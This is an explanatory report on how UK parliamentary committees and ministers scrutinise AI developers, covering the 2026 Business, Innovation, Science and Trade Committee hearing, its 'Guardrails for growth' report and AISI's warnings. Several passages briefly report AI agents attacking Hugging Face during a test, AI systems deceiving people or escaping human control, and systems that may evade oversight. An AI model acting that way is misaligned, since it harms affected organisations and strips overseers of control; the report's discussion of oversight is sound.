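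Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), was in the same position in 2018. Collins's committee wanted to question him after revelations that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data about Facebook users. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Collins admitted that Zuckerberg did not normally come under Parliament's jurisdiction, but said he would the next time he entered the country. In November 2018 the committee sat with members of eight other countries' parliaments and left an empty chair for Zuckerberg, who had by then refused to appear three times. In *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019), the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee judged that he had shown "contempt" towards Parliament, but the House made no such finding.

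OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei live in the United States, so a committee could summon them only while they were visiting the UK. Google DeepMind is easier to reach, because its headquarters and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, are in London. A committee could also summon the British staff of an American developer, but those employees may not have the documents it wants or the authority to release them.

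By convention, a Commons committee does not summon members of either house, so it could only invite Lord Booth-Smith, who works for Anthropic, or Rishi Sunak, who advises the company. Collins complained in the House of Commons' *Privileges Debate* (2019) that in some circumstances it would be wrong for a peer to rely on this privilege.

### The visitor with the documents

Collins's committee obtained Facebook's internal papers from Ted Kramer, the founder of Six4Three, an American app developer that was suing Facebook in California. Kramer had access to the papers, which the court there had sealed, and he came to London on business in November 2018. The committee ordered him to hand them over on 19 November and reported two days later that he had not complied, according to UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*. It also sent the Serjeant at Arms, the official who keeps order in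 the Commons, to his hotel, according to Bates's *MPs send serjeant-at-arms to seize secret Facebook papers*. Kramer then handed over the papers, and the committee published 250 pages on 5 December.

The papers showed that Facebook had let selected companies, including Netflix and Airbnb, keep or gain access to data about users' friends after it had restricted other developers. One email discussion from 2013 mentioned 5,200 apps with special access. Zuckerberg, who had turned down every invitation, responded on his Facebook page within four hours of the papers' publication.

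Kramer could probably have kept the documents. The BBC thought a refusal would have brought him nothing worse than a stern letter. The *Observer* had reported that he was warned of fines and even imprisonment, but Kennon found it inconceivable that any parliamentary official had the authority to make such a threat. Kramer seems to have complied because he preferred not to test a weak order.

Kramer faced legal trouble for handing the papers over, because parliamentary privilege protects Parliament's own publications from the courts but did not cover what he had done. Three years later the litigation in California was still going on, and Collins said that Facebook had challenged whether Kramer had needed to comply. Collins worried that a whistleblower could end up in the same trouble. Evans knew of witnesses who had asked for a formal order because they wanted legal cover for giving evidence.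 An AI developer's employee who is bound by a confidentiality agreement might well do the same, but an order that nobody can enforce gives rather weak protection.

The method also depends on luck, because a committee needs somebody who has the papers, is in Britain and is unwilling to defy it. The committee would have had to leave Kramer alone if his lawsuit had been in England, because the Commons has a rule against interfering in live UK court cases.

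### Google and OpenAI stay away

In February 2025 Onwurah's committee and the Culture, Media and Sport Committee held a joint session on AI and copyright. The government had proposed letting developers train commercial models on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. The committees invited Google and OpenAI, but Screen Daily reported that both declined because the government's consultation was still open. That was a weak reason, because MPs have most use for the companies' answers while a consultation is open, even though the companies may not have finished writing their responses.

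Google was choosing which subjects to discuss in public, rather than avoiding Onwurah altogether. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Google* (2025) follows up a hearing held that same month, on 25 February, for the committee's inquiry into misinformation and harmful algorithms.

Onwurah wrote to the two companies' policy directors on 12 March instead of issuing a summons. Her letter set out four questions, with a deadline of 2 April. She asked, among other things, whether the companies had proposed simple technical means for creators to exercise their rights, and whether they would publish their responses to the consultation. The committee wanted to see those responses even if the companies did not publish them. She also asked the companies to send representatives to any future public session.

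Google and OpenAI both replied on the day of the deadline. Google (2025) attached its full response and offered to attend future sessions. It argued that publishers could already opt out through robots.txt, a file specifying what automated programs may collect from a website, and warned against making developers disclose their training data in detail. OpenAI (2025) also replied by letter, which the committee published on 29 April.

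The committee got documents from Google within three weeks of sending a polite letter, while ten months of formal procedure against Cummings had produced nothing. The success was limited, since Google said it was going to publish its response anyway. The committee received written arguments that the company had already prepared for ministers, and lost the chance to question the company as it made them.

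### The offence that Parliament did not create

In October 2016 the House of Commons asked its Committee of Privileges to consider how the House could enforce its committees' powers. Two witnesses had misled an earlier inquiry into phone hacking at Rupert Murdoch's News International, and their only punishment was an admonition. The Committee of Privileges took until May 2021 to propose a new criminal offence. Its draft bill, which The Critic printed, would have covered any individual who failed "without reasonable excuse" to comply with a select committee's summons.

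The final version of the proposal followed in June 2022. Sir Bernard Jenkin, a Conservative member of the committee, explained in the House of Commons' *Committee of Privileges* (2022) that the Speaker would issue the summons, as a check on committees that acted rashly. The proposed maximum sentence fell from two years in prison to six months. Refusing to attend or produce papers would be a crime, but giving unsatisfactory answers would not. Courts would decide guilt and punishment, so the government's majority could no longer protect a witness by voting against a penalty.

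Involving the courts was also the main objection. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, and MPs are protective of it. Lord Judge, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, explained the problem to the Committee of Privileges. A witness who is prosecuted becomes a defendant, and the court must then give them a fair trial. If the defendant claimed to have stayed away after watching the committee bully somebody else, a jury would have to consider how MPs had behaved, and could acquit without giving reasons. Lord Judge still thought that legislation was the only solution if the Commons wanted one.

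Evans thought the danger was exaggerated. He had found no serious conflict between courts and legislatures in countries that had put such powers into law, including Australia and New Zealand. But he had also found no case of anyone using the penalties, so his findings are weak evidence of what would happen in a real prosecution.

Rees-Mogg thought that two years in prison was wholly disproportionate to the offence, and that a more formal system might intimidate people who would have come willingly. He also wanted figures on attendance, because he did not see a sufficient case for a new law if a thousand witnesses had attended for every one who refused. Sir Robert Neill, who chaired the Justice Committee, supported legislation but disliked that the first draft would have made the Speaker's certificate conclusive proof against the defendant.

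The most important objection for AI developers came from Jenkin, who asked whether Rupert Murdoch would have appeared in 2011 if the law had given him a formal process for fighting the summons. At present, a company's lawyers can say only that the decision whether to attend is about reputation. Under the proposed law they could contest the summons, and a frontier developer can afford to do that for a long time. Lord Judge replied that the threat of conviction should make attendance more likely, which is probably true of most people but less certain of a company that wants delay.

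The offence would not have brought Zuckerberg to London either, because it applied only to individuals within reach of British courts. The 2021 text also did not make a company itself liable.

Jenkin told MPs in 2022 that he suspected the government would struggle to find time for the bill. UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts* records that ministers published a response that October and that the inquiry closed without a new law on 30 May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for the general election. An earlier government had agreed, after a joint committee's report in 2013, that making contempt a crime was not the right approach. The reform needed the time and votes of the government's majority to become law, even though it would have taken a decision away from that majority.

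### Why companies come, and whom they send

Committees get most of the witnesses they want without formally summoning them. House of Lords committees gained the power to summon witnesses in 2008, but none had used it by November 2021. Hinting at an unspecified sanction had been enough to persuade the few reluctant witnesses.

Collins thought that chief executives attend because they fear for their reputations. Murdoch also had a British broadcasting licence to consider, and Jenkin believed that the hearing improved Murdoch's reputation. AI developers have no such licence, but they sell to the government, want land and electricity for data centres, and may one day face a bill that MPs can amend. A developer that stays away also lets its rivals describe the industry to the people who would write the rules. That pressure is weaker if the rivals stay away too, as Google and OpenAI did in 2025.

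In practice, a company that attends still chooses whom to send. Facebook sent the representatives it called most appropriate, but Collins's committee found them badly briefed on crucial issues. They promised written answers, but the letters left questions open. The committee had no doubt that this was deliberate.

Such witnesses can still be useful. Richard Allan, a Facebook policy executive, admitted to the committee that Zuckerberg and "all of us" had known that outside developers still had access to users' data after a 2011 settlement with the American regulator. But a policy executive usually knows the company's position much better than the evidence behind it. A chief executive can promise a change on the spot and is responsible if it does not happen. A safety researcher knows which tests a model failed, which the company skipped for lack of time, and whether anyone argued against releasing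 the model.

Google's government affairs staff told Onwurah in their reply that "there are no copies of the training content in the model itself". Yet "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at Google and OpenAI, had shown that an early OpenAI model could reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. The two claims may be compatible, depending on what counts as a copy. An MP could have asked one of those researchers to explain how at a hearing, whereas a policy manager would probably have promised to answer later in writing.

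## What can a committee inquiry achieve when the governing party holds most of its seats?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta sent witnesses to the House of Commons on 13 October 2026 at the invitation of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Google and OpenAI had turned down MPs in February 2025. Labour holds seven of the committee's eleven seats, including that of the chair, Liam Byrne, and the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats have two each. On 18 November the committee published a report asking the Labour government for the AI law it had dropped, and for a regulator that could stop a company training or releasing a model. Ministers could not prevent the committee from publishing the report, but they do not have to follow any of its recommendations.

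### How a trade committee came to question AI developers

Until the summer of 2026 Byrne's committee was the Business and Trade Committee, and AI safety belonged mainly to Onwurah's science committee. Byrne's committee made AI one of its seven priorities for 2026, but mostly because of AI's effects on productivity and jobs. Narayan and two other ministers gave evidence on 8 July at the last session of the committee's first AI inquiry, according to its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

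Burnham became prime minister later that month and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI. The Cabinet Office, the culture department and an enlarged business department divided its work between them, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) explains. Byrne's committee took on science and innovation and was renamed. AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which a different committee shadows, but Byrne interpreted his own committee's part of the subject broadly. A prime minister can rearrange departments this way without first winning a vote in Parliament, which may leave several committees each covering part of a subject.

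In September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Byrne sent the four developers ten questions. They covered compulsory safety testing, AISI's access to models and training data, and whether executives who approve a release should be personally responsible for it, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. The committee also asked whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including cases where an AI system deceived people or escaped human control, LBC reported. Byrne gave them until 29 September to say whether they would attend the hearing, and asked for written answers beforehand.

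Asking for answers in advance makes it harder for a policy executive to avoid a question by promising to write later, but it also gives the company's lawyers time to prepare safe answers. Byrne made his own view clear in his letter, writing that British policy and international agreements were "not yet fit for the future".

### Three hours of evidence

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard three panels at hourly intervals, according to its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Four researchers came first, then the companies, then the officials. With eleven witnesses in about three hours, each had roughly a quarter of an hour, which is not long enough to examine how anyone tested a model.

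All four company witnesses worked on policy, but the researchers had inside knowledge of their own. Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler had left OpenAI in 2024, Geoffrey Irving had been AISI's chief scientist, and Aengus Lynch was an AI researcher. Infobae described all four researchers as former employees turned whistleblowers. Because the researchers spoke first, MPs could put their criticisms to the companies an hour later.

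The former employees questioned the industry's safety culture, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. They told MPs about commercial pressure, and about contract terms and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat to former employees' shares after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on it in Vox in May 2024. Kokotajlo's and Adler's direct knowledge of the company was about two years old by the hearing, so it was better evidence of how OpenAI had treated its staff than of how it tested its current models.

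Lord Booth-Smith, for Anthropic, told MPs that the rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon wanted some elements to be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, and thought that relying entirely on voluntary commitments was a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. When asked whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind replied that the company's priority was to work on standards. Meta's Rob Sherman was glad that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors. Larter and Sherman would not endorse binding rules, but neither rejected them outright.

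Much of this was already public. OpenAI had supported stricter British rules a month earlier, when Duff Gordon urged ministers to use the political opportunity, as quoted in Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología*. Sherman had told another committee in February that the government's strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The hearing's main contribution was the direct comparison, because MPs can learn more from Larter's answer when a competitor has just said yes to much the same question.

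OpenAI wanted the law to cover only the most advanced laboratories and to spare start-ups. This position fits Stigler's theory of capture rather badly, because such rules would not burden small competitors, though they would bind Google and Meta.

MPs also asked what the companies would do if MI5, MI6, GCHQ or AISI warned them that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI could pause the model's training or deployment, or not release it. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both added that they might not be able to switch off a model running on another company's systems, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Booth-Smith's promise is also weak because Anthropic would decide whether the evidence was convincing.

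As reassurance, Duff Gordon noted that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't refuse enough", as quoted in LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release for safety, even when no law requires it. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it could have released the model without breaking any British rule about frontier safety.

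The officials were the most useful witnesses for anyone who wanted legislation. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, said that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models, and cannot stop a company from releasing one the institute considers dangerous. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, confirmed when asked that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment.

De Zoete's answer was not new either. The institute had told the Commons science committee much the same before the 2024 election, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Little's answer mattered more because she runs the department that AISI belongs to, and ministers can now hardly present AISI's testing as a form of regulation.

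Byrne told Wired that he had wanted to expose the companies' disagreements and to show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. A company could reasonably complain that he had reached his verdict before hearing the evidence, but that does not weaken what de Zoete and Little said, because they were describing their own institutions and had no obvious reason to help him.

### Ten gaps and a regulator to fill them

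The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), four weeks after the hearing. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

| Gap | Position in 2026 | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable harms | Each developer sets its own safety thresholds | Ministers set the limits, with technical evidence from AISI |
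| Access to models | AISI tests what developers choose to share | A legal right of access |
| Safety claims | Developers judge their own systems | A regulator can require independent verification |
| Training, testing and internal use | No binding rules on containment | The regulator can pause high-risk training and tests |
| Evidence before release | Developers have no duty to submit any | Compulsory safety assessments that outsiders examine |
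| Incidents | Reporting is fragmented | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses |
| Power to stop | AISI cannot block a release | The regulator can delay, ban or suspend a system |
| Irreversible release | Nobody can reliably recall a widely copied model | Stronger safeguards for such releases |
| Liability | Responsibility is unclear along the supply chain | Clear responsibility and routes to redress |
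| Whistleblowers | Contracts and money can deter staff from speaking | Protected channels and stronger protection |

The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. It wanted the bill to be part of a wider plan that also included a duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing AI, and an international convention. The present session began in May 2026 and sessions usually last about a year, so even if the government agreed at once, it might not introduce the bill until mid-2027.

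Most AI laws neglect the fourth gap because they usually start to apply when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a duty that began at release would not have covered what OpenAI did, but a rule on containment might have.

A British regulator would still struggle to use the power to pause training. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach. The regulator could order Google DeepMind in London to pause, but it could not easily enforce the same order against a data centre in Texas. Its main threat against a foreign developer would be to keep a model off the British market. Even that would do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committee described these models as difficult to control after release, and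 Chinese companies are producing more and more of them.

A statute that compelled access would face a similar problem, because a company would probably obey Washington if told not to share a model. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The government replied that AISI was still collaborating closely with the company. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reports that the White House had also banned British access to the latest American models, until lobbying by Narayan helped to reverse the ban.

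Keeping the new regulator separate from AISI helps with testing. Developers show AISI unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds, and they might show much less to a body that could block a release. But the regulator would need evidence, and AISI would be the obvious source. Developers could then treat AISI as the regulator's investigator, even if the two were formally separate. The regulator would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as AISI and the developers, and the developers can pay far more.

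The committee presented all this as a way to help the economy. It cited an OECD estimate that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, and calculated that this would be worth up to £38 billion a year and £400 billion after ten years. Those figures use the top of the range, and the bottom gives about £12 billion and £120 billion. The argument also depends on safety rules making people trust AI more, and on that trust making them use it more. That is plausible, but the OECD estimated what AI might do for productivity, not what a safety law would add.

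Politically, it was a sensible argument for Labour MPs to put to a government that had made growth its first mission.

### Why Labour MPs asked their own government for a law

Before 2010 the party whips in effect chose the members of select committees, and each committee then elected a chair the whips had usually agreed on beforehand. In 2001 the Labour government's whips left two awkward Labour chairs, Gwyneth Dunwoody and Donald Anderson, off their committees, and MPs voted to put them back. After the expenses scandal of 2009, a committee chaired by the Labour MP Tony Wright proposed elections in its report "Rebuilding the House", and the Commons accepted the proposal early in 2010.

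The parties now divide the chairs according to their strength in the House. Only members of the party allocated a chair may stand for it, but every MP can vote in a secret ballot. A Labour MP who wants one of Labour's chairs can therefore seek Conservative and Liberal Democrat votes, and is unlikely to win many by promising to be lenient with ministers. The whips can still make their preferences known, but they cannot check how MPs voted. Each party elects its ordinary committee members separately.

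Committees try hard to agree on their reports. The chair proposes a draft, and the members go through it in private, paragraph by paragraph. Any member can propose an amendment and force a vote, known as a division, which then appears in the formal minutes. Members usually avoid divisions because ministers find it much easier to dismiss a report if the committee split along party lines. Seeking agreement can weaken a report, because members sometimes settle for vaguer wording or include everybody's favourite proposal.

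Labour had enough members on Byrne's committee to block its report. A chair votes only to break a tie, which left six Labour votes and four from the other parties. If everyone had attended, the six Labour members could have defeated the report by voting together. With all four opposition members in favour, Byrne needed at least one Labour colleague to reach a tie, which he could then have broken himself.

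Careers matter too. A chair receives extra pay, press attention and a position that does not depend on the prime minister. Byrne had already been Chief Secretary to the Treasury under Gordon Brown, so he had less to gain from pleasing Burnham than a new MP hoping for a first government job. But some chairs clearly do still want to be ministers. Darren Jones chaired the same committee while Labour was in opposition and later joined the cabinet. He had left the government by September 2026, when he called for compulsory testing of frontier models, as reported in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

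None of these reasons is specific to AI. Two others probably made this report easier to support. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation, so the members were asking ministers to keep a promise, and two of the biggest developers had just told the committee they would accept some binding regulation.

A report also lets MPs disagree with the government at much less risk than a vote does. An MP who votes against the government on a bill may lose the whip, and the government may lose the vote, whereas a committee report changes nothing by itself. The same seven Labour members could vote with the government against an AI amendment the following week. Their criticism shows that the party is not united on voluntary rules, but not that any of them would rebel.

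### A second committee with a different law in mind

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for an AI law two months earlier. It has six MPs and six peers, so Labour cannot count on a majority. The committee chooses its own chair, who in 2026 was another Labour MP, Alex Sobel.

Its report of 14 September started from the same weakness: regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block them. Sobel said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that no country's current approach to AI was fit for purpose. He wanted a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

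The proposed law was much broader than Byrne's. It would cover everyone in the supply chain, from the developer to the organisation that uses the system. All of them would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, and riskier uses would carry heavier duties. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee wanted a complete ban on some practices, such as subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of biometric data, and a public consultation on the details. Its concerns included facial scanning in public places, deepfakes and the unfair disciplining of workers, which may involve fairly ordinary software.

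| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Byrne's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 September 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Main concern | Rights of people affected by AI | Dangerous capabilities and loss of control |
| Who would have duties | The whole supply chain | Mainly developers of high-risk systems |
| New regulator | One for all AI | One separate from AISI |
| Complete bans | Some uses | Individual systems, if the regulator finds them too dangerous |

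The comparison roughly tests whether elected chairs explain the criticism. The whole House elected Byrne but not Sobel, yet both their committees asked for legislation and a regulator. In May 2024 the science committee, under the Conservative Greg Clark, had also worried that AISI could not force developers to hand over models before release. It wanted the institute to name the models it had tested and say whether it had asked for changes. The House had elected Clark too, and he, like Byrne, was writing about his own party's government. Electing chairs may make committees bolder, but Sobel's report suggests that such criticism does not require it.

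The human rights committee also heard contrary evidence from several regulators, who said they lacked resources more than legal powers. New powers would be of little use unless the government paid for staff to exercise them. However, no existing regulator is responsible for how developers train frontier models, so these regulators' experience is weak evidence about that gap.

Both committees' reports favoured legislation, but they asked for different laws, which could weaken their combined pressure on ministers. OpenAI supported binding rules for a few leading laboratories and opposed them for smaller companies, so it could accept much of what Byrne wanted while resisting Sobel's plan. A minister who wanted to delay could cite the difference as a reason to hold a consultation.

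### What ministers owe the committee

The government customarily replies to a select committee's report within two months, so it has until 18 January 2027. It can reject every recommendation, and the committee cannot introduce its own bill or force the department to give a better reply.

The government answered the June report on investment by Byrne's committee in 40 days, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Investing in the UK economy* (2026). But ministers fully accepted only six of the 36 recommendations in an earlier report on small businesses and otherwise repeated existing schemes, members complained in the Business and Trade Committee's *Government must think again on plan for Britain's small businesses*. The members called the reply "inadequate" and demanded a new one within two months, but they could not force ministers to provide it. A single count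 of accepted recommendations is a poor measure of influence, because governments sometimes adopt an idea long after rejecting it.

On 30 November, before he had to reply to Byrne's report, Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, to the Liaison Committee, a body made up mainly of select committee chairs. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wanted countries to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should check how they manage risks. Both ideas are in Byrne's report, but Burnham was proposing them as an international agreement, to be reached during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In the meantime, he was asking companies to be transparent. Byrne's committee had warned ministers that negotiations abroad must not delay a law at home.

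The timing does not prove that the report influenced him. Downing Street attributed his concern to briefings from AISI and conversations with the heads of AI companies. Byrne's committee had at least already published a detailed list of the powers a British law would need.

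## What do questions, letters and debates get out of ministers and companies?

MPs can put parliamentary questions to ministers, but not to companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. To find out something about a developer, an MP has to ask a minister who may know it or get a committee to write to the company. Neither route needs a majority, but a motion ordering ministers to release papers does. The table lists the tools roughly from those the government controls least to those it controls most.

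| Tool | Who can start it | Reply owed | If the reply is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | Any MP or peer | A written answer, by custom within a week in the Commons and ten working days in the Lords | The member can ask again |
| Oral question | Any MP or peer, but places are limited | A spoken answer on a set day | The member gets a follow-up, and others can join in |
| Urgent question | Any MP, if the Speaker agrees | A minister comes to the Commons that day | Other MPs can press the same point |
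| Committee letter | A committee's chair | None by law; ministers normally reply | The chair can publish it, write again or invite the sender to a hearing |
| Backbench debate | Backbenchers, if a committee of backbenchers picks their subject | A minister's speech | Members can apply for another debate |
| Opposition day | Opposition parties, on dates the government sets | A minister's speech | The opposition can force a vote, which ministers can ignore |
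| Humble address | In practice the opposition, on its own days | The papers, if the motion passes | The House can find ministers in contempt |

Under the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules for ministers, those who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to offer to resign, which gives them a good reason not to lie in reply. But they face no penalty for being vague, and the Speaker does not judge the quality of answers. Members therefore tend to learn most when they ask for something specific, such as a number, a date or whether a legal duty exists.

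### Nine peers ask about an AI law

In an oral question in the House of Lords on 16 July 2026, a peer pointed out that AISI could not compel companies to work with it and asked, "Can the Minister therefore tell us when we will have AI regulation?" The minister replied that "we will legislate where we need to", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. She cited the Online Safety Act as an example of the government doing so, and said she preferred rules designed for particular sectors.

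Eight more peers asked questions. One, an adviser to the law firm DLA Piper, asked whether Britain would follow Australia in adopting mandatory AI standards. The minister talked about infrastructure and training for ten million workers, and did not mention Australia. Another peer asked what benefits and staff cuts the government expected from spending £3 billion on AI. The minister gave no figures, but said the government was setting up an AI Economics Institute to advise on jobs and the public finances. A viscount asked whether regulators would get further duties, whether they had the resources for those already planned, and whether the new prime minister supported this approach. The minister answered only the question about resources.

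The last peer suggested that an AI bill would give investors and citizens more clarity than a separate approach for each sector. The minister said the government would look for gaps in the law and "act if we need to".

These answers contained a few facts, such as the new institute, but nothing new about legislation. The government had given much the same answer on 26 January, when peers asked about superintelligent AI. According to Westminster Brief, it relied then on existing regulators, informed by AISI's findings. A peer followed up by quoting a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". In July nobody asked the minister what would count as a need to legislate, a question that would have been harder to answer with a general statement.

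Prime Minister's Questions gets far more attention, but the answers are not necessarily better. On 9 September Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham said that Davey was "absolutely right that AI poses risks to our national security" but that AI could also help keep the country safer. He invited members of every party to join the discussion. In LBC's account he neither confirmed nor denied the report. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told journalists that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, though Davey had asked about Anthropic's model.

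Urgent questions work better when something has just happened and ministers have not yet settled on a standard answer. The Speaker decides whether to grant one and need not explain a refusal. The government cannot block an urgent question, but it chooses which minister answers. Peers can usually question a minister about the same matter soon afterwards.

After Burnham abolished the science department in July 2026, an urgent question put pressure on the new government to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, 2026). The question could make a minister explain the reorganisation, but only after Burnham had decided on it.

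### Letters with a deadline

In September 2025 the Treasury Committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services about AI in banking and insurance. It gave them until 1 October to reply, City AM reported. The committee asked for their views on regulation. It also asked how they prepared for system failures, what contact they had with the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, and how they would respond if the Treasury designated them as "critical third parties".

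A critical third party is a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A 2023 act lets the Treasury designate these suppliers, which gives regulators powers over the services they provide to financial firms. Ministers could therefore impose the rules the committee was asking about without a new bill. The Treasury had not designated any companies at the time, and the committee criticised the delay in its January 2026 report.

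The Treasury does not need the firms' consent to designate them, so their opinions on designation matter less than their preparations for failure. A bank can tell its regulator how it uses a model, but it may know little about what its supplier would do if the model stopped working.

In September, Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the attack on Hugging Face. She asked about the government's "assessment" of the incident and its "discussions" with developers, which a minister could answer by saying that officials take the matter seriously and meet the companies regularly. Her questions about reporting requirements, and about whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident", are harder to avoid.

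According to the letter from the House of Commons, she also told Narayan that she intended to publish his reply, so even an evasive one would be public. No rule required him to meet her deadline. By 13 October MPs had a clear answer to part of what she had asked, because Cat Little had confirmed to Byrne's committee that the whole regime was voluntary. A minister can have officials redraft a letter until it commits the government to very little, but a witness at a hearing has to respond on the spot, and an MP can immediately ask what a vague answer means.

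Onwurah's criticism in the same letter may have contributed to Matt Clifford's resignation from ARIA two days later, but an appointment is much easier to reverse than a policy on AI regulation.

### Debates, and a vote the government could lose

Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, won only four seats in 2024, but its MP Ben Lake led a Commons debate on emerging AI risks on 19 November 2026, the day after Byrne's committee published its report. Lake argued that regulation had fallen behind the development of more powerful systems, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. He wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek common standards because, as he later put it, "AI systems do not respect national borders".

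Eleven days later Burnham promised to do roughly that. Lake welcomed the promise, but there is little reason to think his debate caused it. International standards were also fairly easy for ministers to support, since they impose no immediate duty on anyone in Britain. A debate on why Labour had dropped its own bill would have been harder for them, though a minister could still have replied that the government would legislate where necessary.

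Opposition days allow a more direct challenge. The official opposition gets 17 of the 20 days in a session and the next largest opposition party gets three. Either could propose a motion quoting Labour's manifesto on binding regulation, and make Labour MPs vote against it, abstain or defy their whips. That party would give up a day it could have used to debate hospitals or taxes, and the motion would not create law even if it passed. In 2017, after the then government had taken to letting opposition motions pass and ignoring them, it promised a ministerial statement within 12 weeks of any such defeat.

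A humble address is different because the House treats it as binding. Formally, it is a request to the monarch for papers that ministers hold. In November 2018 the Commons used one to request the government's full legal advice on its Brexit agreement. Ministers published only a summary, so MPs voted by 311 to 293 on 4 December to find them in contempt, and the government published the full advice the next day. The same House took almost ten months to admonish Dominic Cummings, who was not an MP, but it can put pressure on ministers sooner because they sit in the Commons and regularly have to answer to it.

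A government with a majority can block a humble address only if its MPs are willing to be seen blocking it. Theresa May had no majority in 2018, but Keir Starmer had a very large one in February 2026, when the Conservatives demanded papers about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. The appointment had become a scandal because of Mandelson's friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ministers wanted to withhold anything they thought would harm national security or foreign relations. Labour backbenchers objected to ministers making that judgement alone, so the government agreed to let the Intelligence and Security Committee, a cross-party group that works largely in secret, examine the sensitive papers. The motion then passed without a vote.

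The same procedure could obtain officials' advice from 2024 and 2025 on the missing AI bill, which would help to show whether ministers dropped it because of pressure from developers. It would probably fail at present. Dozens of Labour MPs were unwilling to protect ministers over Mandelson, but few voters have heard of the AI bill. It could also do some damage if it covered AISI's unpublished test results, because developers might then share less with the institute. A narrower motion that asked only for advice to ministers would largely avoid this. (The Australian Senate has a similar power to order documents, and the government there has no majority to stop it.)

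### The prime minister before the Liaison Committee

By convention, prime ministers have answered questions from the Liaison Committee since 2002, usually two or three times a year. Twelve committee chairs, including Byrne and Onwurah, attended Starmer's appearance on 23 March 2026, and the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records 107 questions. Ten of the twelve were Labour MPs, but they already held their chairs and knew their subjects, and each could follow up an evasive answer, which most MPs cannot do at Prime Minister's Questions.

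Burnham first appeared before the committee on 30 November. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, had written to him the day before (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026)). He asked AISI to publish their letter and read parts of it to the committee. The government put the four-page letter online at about 3.25 that afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026), so the chairs had little or no time to study it before questioning him. His own two-page letter to the chairs (Burnham, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026)) appeared that evening, after the session.

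De Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, as quoted in Self's *Burnham* (2026). They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. They wrote that this had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

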